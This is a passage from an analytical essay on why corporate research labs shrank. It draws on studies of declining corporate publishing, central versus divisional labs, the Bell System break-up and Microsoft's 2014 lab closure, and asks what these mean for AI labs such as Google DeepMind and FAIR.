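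Among firms that published at all, average articles per year fell by about 60% over the period, while average patents in the sample doubled. Part of the fall came from newer firms that did little science, so Arora and colleagues compared each firm with its own past. Firms that were already publishing in the early 1980s cut their output by about a quarter per decade, from roughly 19 articles a year to 14. Articles in the most influential journals fell by about a third, while those in the least influential hardly changed. IBM's output fell from 1,212 articles in 1992 to 602 in 2006, while its patents more than quadrupled.

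These firms might have published less only because they had become more secretive, which could also explain the fall in Google's papers. Arora and colleagues tested this on 26,884 acquisitions. If firms still valued science but had stopped publishing it, they should have kept paying extra for companies with strong scientific records. In the earlier half of the period, a company with 10% more publications sold for about 1.7% more. In the later half, publications added nothing to the price, though patents were worth as much as before.

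The economists also argued that secrecy didn't explain the decline, because a secretive firm would mainly hold back applied work, and the biggest fall was in papers in influential journals, which mostly publish basic science. This argument is weaker for AI, where a fall in influential papers could easily be due to secrecy. The paper that introduced the transformer, for example, was both highly influential and immediately useful to Google's competitors.

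Investors also came to value science less. Firms with long-running research programs were worth $4.2 billion on average and had a stock of 286 articles, with older articles given less weight. In the 1980s, a firm with 1% more articles (about 2.9) was worth about 0.06% more, or $2.5 million, which is roughly $900,000 per article. A decade later, the difference was about $295,000 per article.

Arora and colleagues used the fall in the stock-market value of firms' scientific knowledge to work out why firms were doing less research. If research had simply become more expensive, the knowledge firms already had should have become more valuable, much as old houses gain value when building costs rise. Because its value fell instead, they tentatively concluded that firms were getting less benefit from doing their own research. Science itself remained useful, since companies' patents kept citing scientific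 papers that were about ten years old on average. But stock prices reflect investors' beliefs, and the economists left open whether investors were right or merely impatient.

The labs themselves did not necessarily disappear. Knott and Vinokurova (2021), in *The Impact of Corporate Research Labs on Firms' R&D Productivity*, used industry directories to count American corporate labs year by year and found no decline. Research could still have fallen, because a directory can list a lab after its work has changed. A computer scientist who left IBM in 1995 wrote in a Communications of the ACM column that two decades later the company's research lab was full of talent but mainly served IBM's near-term business. FAIR would likewise count as a surviving lab, regardless of what its researchers now do.

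Some evidence also suggests that separate labs could be wasteful. *The Impact of Industrial Research Labs on Firms' R&D Productivity*, which uses directories from 1921 to 1998, estimates that having a lab lowered a firm's R&D productivity by 4.3%. In case studies comparing pairs of firms from three industries, the less productive firm in each pair had a lab that was in some way cut off from the rest of the company. This supports bringing researchers closer to products. But a firm's own productivity doesn't include what others gain from its lab. For example, Xerox's researchers invented the graphical user interface, but Apple and Microsoft made most of the money from it.

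### Why the big labs shrank

American companies built their first large research labs when universities could not supply the science they needed. According to Arora and Belenzon, the firms most likely to invest in research in the 1920s and 1930s used advanced technology in fields where university research lagged, such as electronics and polymer chemistry. Later, universities and start-ups could provide many of the inventions that had once required a corporate lab. *The Effect of Public Science on Corporate R&D* (Arora, Belenzon and colleagues, 2023) found that university inventions replaced corporate ones and reduced companies' demand for their own research, although scientists trained at universities helped firms innovate.

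This explanation fits AI poorly, because universities have far less compute than Google or Meta. In that respect AI resembles polymer chemistry in the 1920s more than chemistry in the 1990s. On March 31, 2023, no more than three weeks before Google merged its labs, Arora and Belenzon even named AI as a field in which corporate research still flourished.

Competition applies much better to AI firms. Many of the great labs belonged to companies with few rivals, so publishing their research gave little help to competitors. Arora, Belenzon and Sheer (2021), in *Knowledge Spillovers and Corporate Investment in Scientific Research*, examined 800,000 corporate publications and the patents that cited them between 1980 and 2015. Companies did more research when they used it in their own inventions, and less when rivals used it. By 2015, rivals' patents cited corporate science roughly twice as often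 as the companies' own patents did.

OpenAI's use of Google's transformer is an extreme case of a rival benefiting from published research. A firm in Google's position can respond by doing less research or by publishing less of it. If secrecy works, the firm still benefits from its research while rivals gain less from it, so the publication limits that frustrated Google's scientists may also have made their budgets easier to justify. But the limits may drive away scientists who want to publish, so they don't necessarily protect research overall.

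Changes in government purchasing may also have weakened the older labs. During the Cold War, a company that won a research race could often expect a large government contract without further competition. Such contracts had become much less common by the mid-1990s. AI firms depend far less on government customers, so any decline from this cause is less likely to recur at their labs.

### Central labs and product labs

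A large company can put its researchers in a corporate lab that reports to headquarters, or divide them among labs run by its product divisions. Argyres and Silverman (2004), in *R&D, organization structure, and the development of corporate technological knowledge*, compared corporations with these two structures. They expected central labs to make it easier for researchers to work across divisions and look beyond a single product. According to Silverman's (2023) summary, firms with more centralized research drew on a broader range of knowledge, and their inventions influenced later technology more broadly.

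This result lends little support to the AI mergers, because the study compares central labs with labs inside product divisions. Google Brain and DeepMind were both largely separate from products before they merged. According to Eklund (2018), studies of this kind measure centralization by counting how many employees work in corporate and divisional labs. A firm with 700 of its 1,000 researchers in the corporate lab would be 70% centralized. By that measure, Google's AI research was highly centralized both in 2022 and after the merger, so the merger would barely change its score.

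The more important change at Google was that a central lab took on the duties of a product division. FAIR is in a similar position because it supplies ideas for Meta's main model. If central labs produced broader inventions because they had no product to serve, the study is an argument against this arrangement.

Central research structures may also have helped by connecting people. In *Organizational Change and the Dynamics of Innovation*, Argyres, Rios and Silverman (2020) studied networks of inventors inside companies to see how formal structure affects research. Silverman later wrote in a summary that central structures made researchers better connected across the firm, which helped them combine ideas. Google's merger could plausibly have had that benefit, because the teams building its language models had barely collaborated. The research gives some support to merging Brain and DeepMind,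 but none to organizing the combined lab around Gemini.

Broader research was not necessarily better for shareholders. In *The Organization of R&D in American Corporations*, Arora, Belenzon and Rios also found that central research was more scientific and had more technical impact. But firms with decentralized research had faster sales growth and higher market values, even though they got fewer patents per dollar of R&D. An executive could reasonably choose product labs based on those results.

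Neither set of results shows that changing a firm's structure would change its research. Firms choose the structure that suits them, and central labs were more common in firms with complex technologies and a narrower range of businesses. In a draft of their follow-up paper, Argyres, Rios and Silverman (2019) acknowledged that the earlier studies compared different firms at one time rather than following firms as they reorganized.

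### The break-up of the Bell System

AT&T's telephone monopoly, the Bell System, is a better example of what happens after a reorganization. Bell employed a million people in 1974. Its research arm, Bell Labs, had produced the transistor and the Unix operating system. Competitors complained that Bell used its control of local telephone lines to shut out other equipment makers and long-distance services. The government sued, and in January 1984 Bell's local telephone business became seven independent regional companies. AT&T kept Bell Labs and the equipment and long-distance businesses.

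Many people feared that Bell Labs would lose money and turn to short-term product work if AT&T was broken up. *The Breakup of the Bell System and its Impact on US Innovation* (Watzinger and Schnitzer, 2022) compares patenting through 1990 in technologies where Bell had held at least five recent patents before the antitrust lawsuit with patenting in similar technologies where it had held fewer. After AT&T agreed to the break-up in 1982, American inventors filed 19% more patents a year in Bell's fields than expected from the comparison technologies, with a plausible range of 7% to 31%.

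Bell's own successors filed about 107 fewer patents a year, or 24% fewer, than Watzinger and Schnitzer estimate Bell would otherwise have filed. The estimate combines the patent records of IBM, Kodak and General Electric, weighted to match Bell's patenting before 1982. IBM has almost half of the weight, and the government dropped a separate antitrust case against IBM on the day it announced the Bell settlement. If that encouraged IBM to patent more, the comparison exaggerates Bell's decline.

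Bell's successors produced more important inventions after the break-up, as measured by patents that ranked in the top tenth of their field by later citations. They filed about 16 more of these patents a year, an increase of 37% over the 1970s level. AT&T raised its R&D budget from about $2 billion at the break-up to $2.7 billion in 1988, according to a 1989 magazine article that Watzinger and Schnitzer quote. About a tenth of Bell Labs' budget still went to basic research, and the Labs' president said that ideas were reaching products 30% faster.

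Watzinger and Schnitzer count four Nobel Prizes and three Turing Awards, computing's highest honor, for work at Bell Labs between 1982 and 1990. One of the Turing winners was Yann LeCun, who later founded FAIR. So more commercial pressure did not quickly end important research at Bell Labs, which is encouraging for Google DeepMind. But the measurements stop in 1990, six years before AT&T spun off most of Bell Labs as part of a new company, Lucent, so they can't show the effects of prolonged pressure.

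The gains outside Bell matter more for the argument about keeping several labs. Established inventors made up 63% of the increase in patents, and companies that had never patented before accounted for the rest. Inventors also tried a wider range of approaches. The Patent Office divides each technology into narrow categories, and the number of categories with at least one new patent rose by 7% relative to similar technologies. Watzinger and Schnitzer concluded that Bell had been trying too few approaches.

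Clarence Hickman built an answering machine at Bell Labs in 1934, but AT&T kept it secret because managers feared that customers would make fewer calls if their conversations might be recorded. Google similarly delayed its chatbot Meena, though its worry was that the chatbot would make mistakes. In both cases, an established company lacked a strong reason to sell its invention until it faced competition.

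The government separated the local telephone companies from the rest of Bell, so other inventors could finally reach customers. It did not split Bell Labs into competing labs, so the breakup was not the reverse of a merger between labs. When Google combined Brain and DeepMind, its rivals could already reach customers. The Bell case therefore supports having several independent companies in a field more than having several labs in one company.

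### Microsoft closes its Silicon Valley lab

In September 2014 Microsoft abruptly closed its research lab in Mountain View as part of a plan to cut about 18,000 jobs. The lab studied privacy, theoretical computer science and distributed computing, in which many computers work together. SiliconANGLE (2014) put its staff at 75, while Lipton (2014), in *Microsoft Closes SVC*, wrote that about 50 people lost their jobs. Microsoft moved some key researchers and their projects to other labs, which may explain the difference.

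*Microsoft SVC*, by Aaronson, described how universities, including MIT, organized visiting posts to support those who had to leave until they found permanent work. Some of the lab's ideas also outlived it. Its Pileus system let programmers balance accuracy against speed by choosing how up to date data had to be. *MSR Silicon Valley Systems Projects I Have Loved*, by Bailis, noted that Microsoft's own cloud database had adopted the idea.

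Researchers disagreed about how much the closure damaged Microsoft. Some argued in an open letter that it had harmed the environment that made the company's research so good. Harry Shum, the executive in charge of research, replied that the company remained committed to fundamental work. Welsh (2014) pointed out in *You'll be fine in Silicon Valley* that the closure affected about 75 people in an organization of more than 1,000, and doubted that it had damaged the organization as a whole.

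Nobody appears to have measured the closure's effect on Microsoft's later research. Welsh's argument about size is reasonable, but even a small closure can frighten people who keep their jobs. If researchers elsewhere in the company concluded that theoretical work was no longer safe, they may have chosen different problems, and a count of the people who left would not show that.

People also leave successful research programs to start companies. Using employment records, Babina and Howell found in *Entrepreneurial Spillovers from Corporate R&D* that when firms spent more on R&D, more employees left to join the founding teams of start-ups, often in different industries, but the number moving to established companies did not change. The recent start-ups by former AI lab staff may therefore be partly an ordinary result of enormous research spending, and their number would probably have risen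 somewhat without any mergers.

### Do the older cases apply to AI?

AI firms have much more money than the companies in these studies. The average firm in the sample of Arora, Belenzon and Patacconi spent $69 million a year on R&D. AT&T spent $2.7 billion on R&D in 1988, which, after adjusting for inflation, is less than 5% of the $205 billion that Alphabet expected to spend on buildings and equipment in 2026. Capital spending is different from R&D, but a company that spends on that scale could easily pay the salaries of a large exploratory lab, even if it had few chips to spare.

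Research also reaches products much faster in AI. The papers that companies' patents cited were about ten years old on average, whereas FAIR released the first Llama within three months of ChatGPT. This speed gives a firm more reason to keep doing research, because it can use the results before its rivals do. But it also makes published results more useful to rivals and encourages managers to expect quick returns from every project.

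Among older firms, drug companies may be the closest match to AI firms, because their products also depend directly on science. They published more articles over time while most other industries published fewer, and there is no clear evidence that investors came to value their science less. But even drug companies published less in the most influential journals. If AI firms follow that pattern, they will keep employing many scientists and producing a lot of research, but less of it will be the most basic kind.

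The Bell evidence is harder to apply to AI because today's leading firms all build large language models. When more companies entered telecommunications, they tried more approaches, but the AI firms may provide less variety than their number suggests. If so, the field loses more when any one of them drops unusual research. However, unlike Bell, which was a monopoly, Google DeepMind has strong rivals that can pursue ideas it neglects.

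It may also be too soon to detect a decline like the one at older firms. IBM's publications took 14 years to halve. If Google DeepMind's publications fell at the same rate as those of firms with established research programs, a quarter per decade, they would drop by only about 8% in three years. Gaps in the databases that researchers use to count papers could easily hide a change that small.
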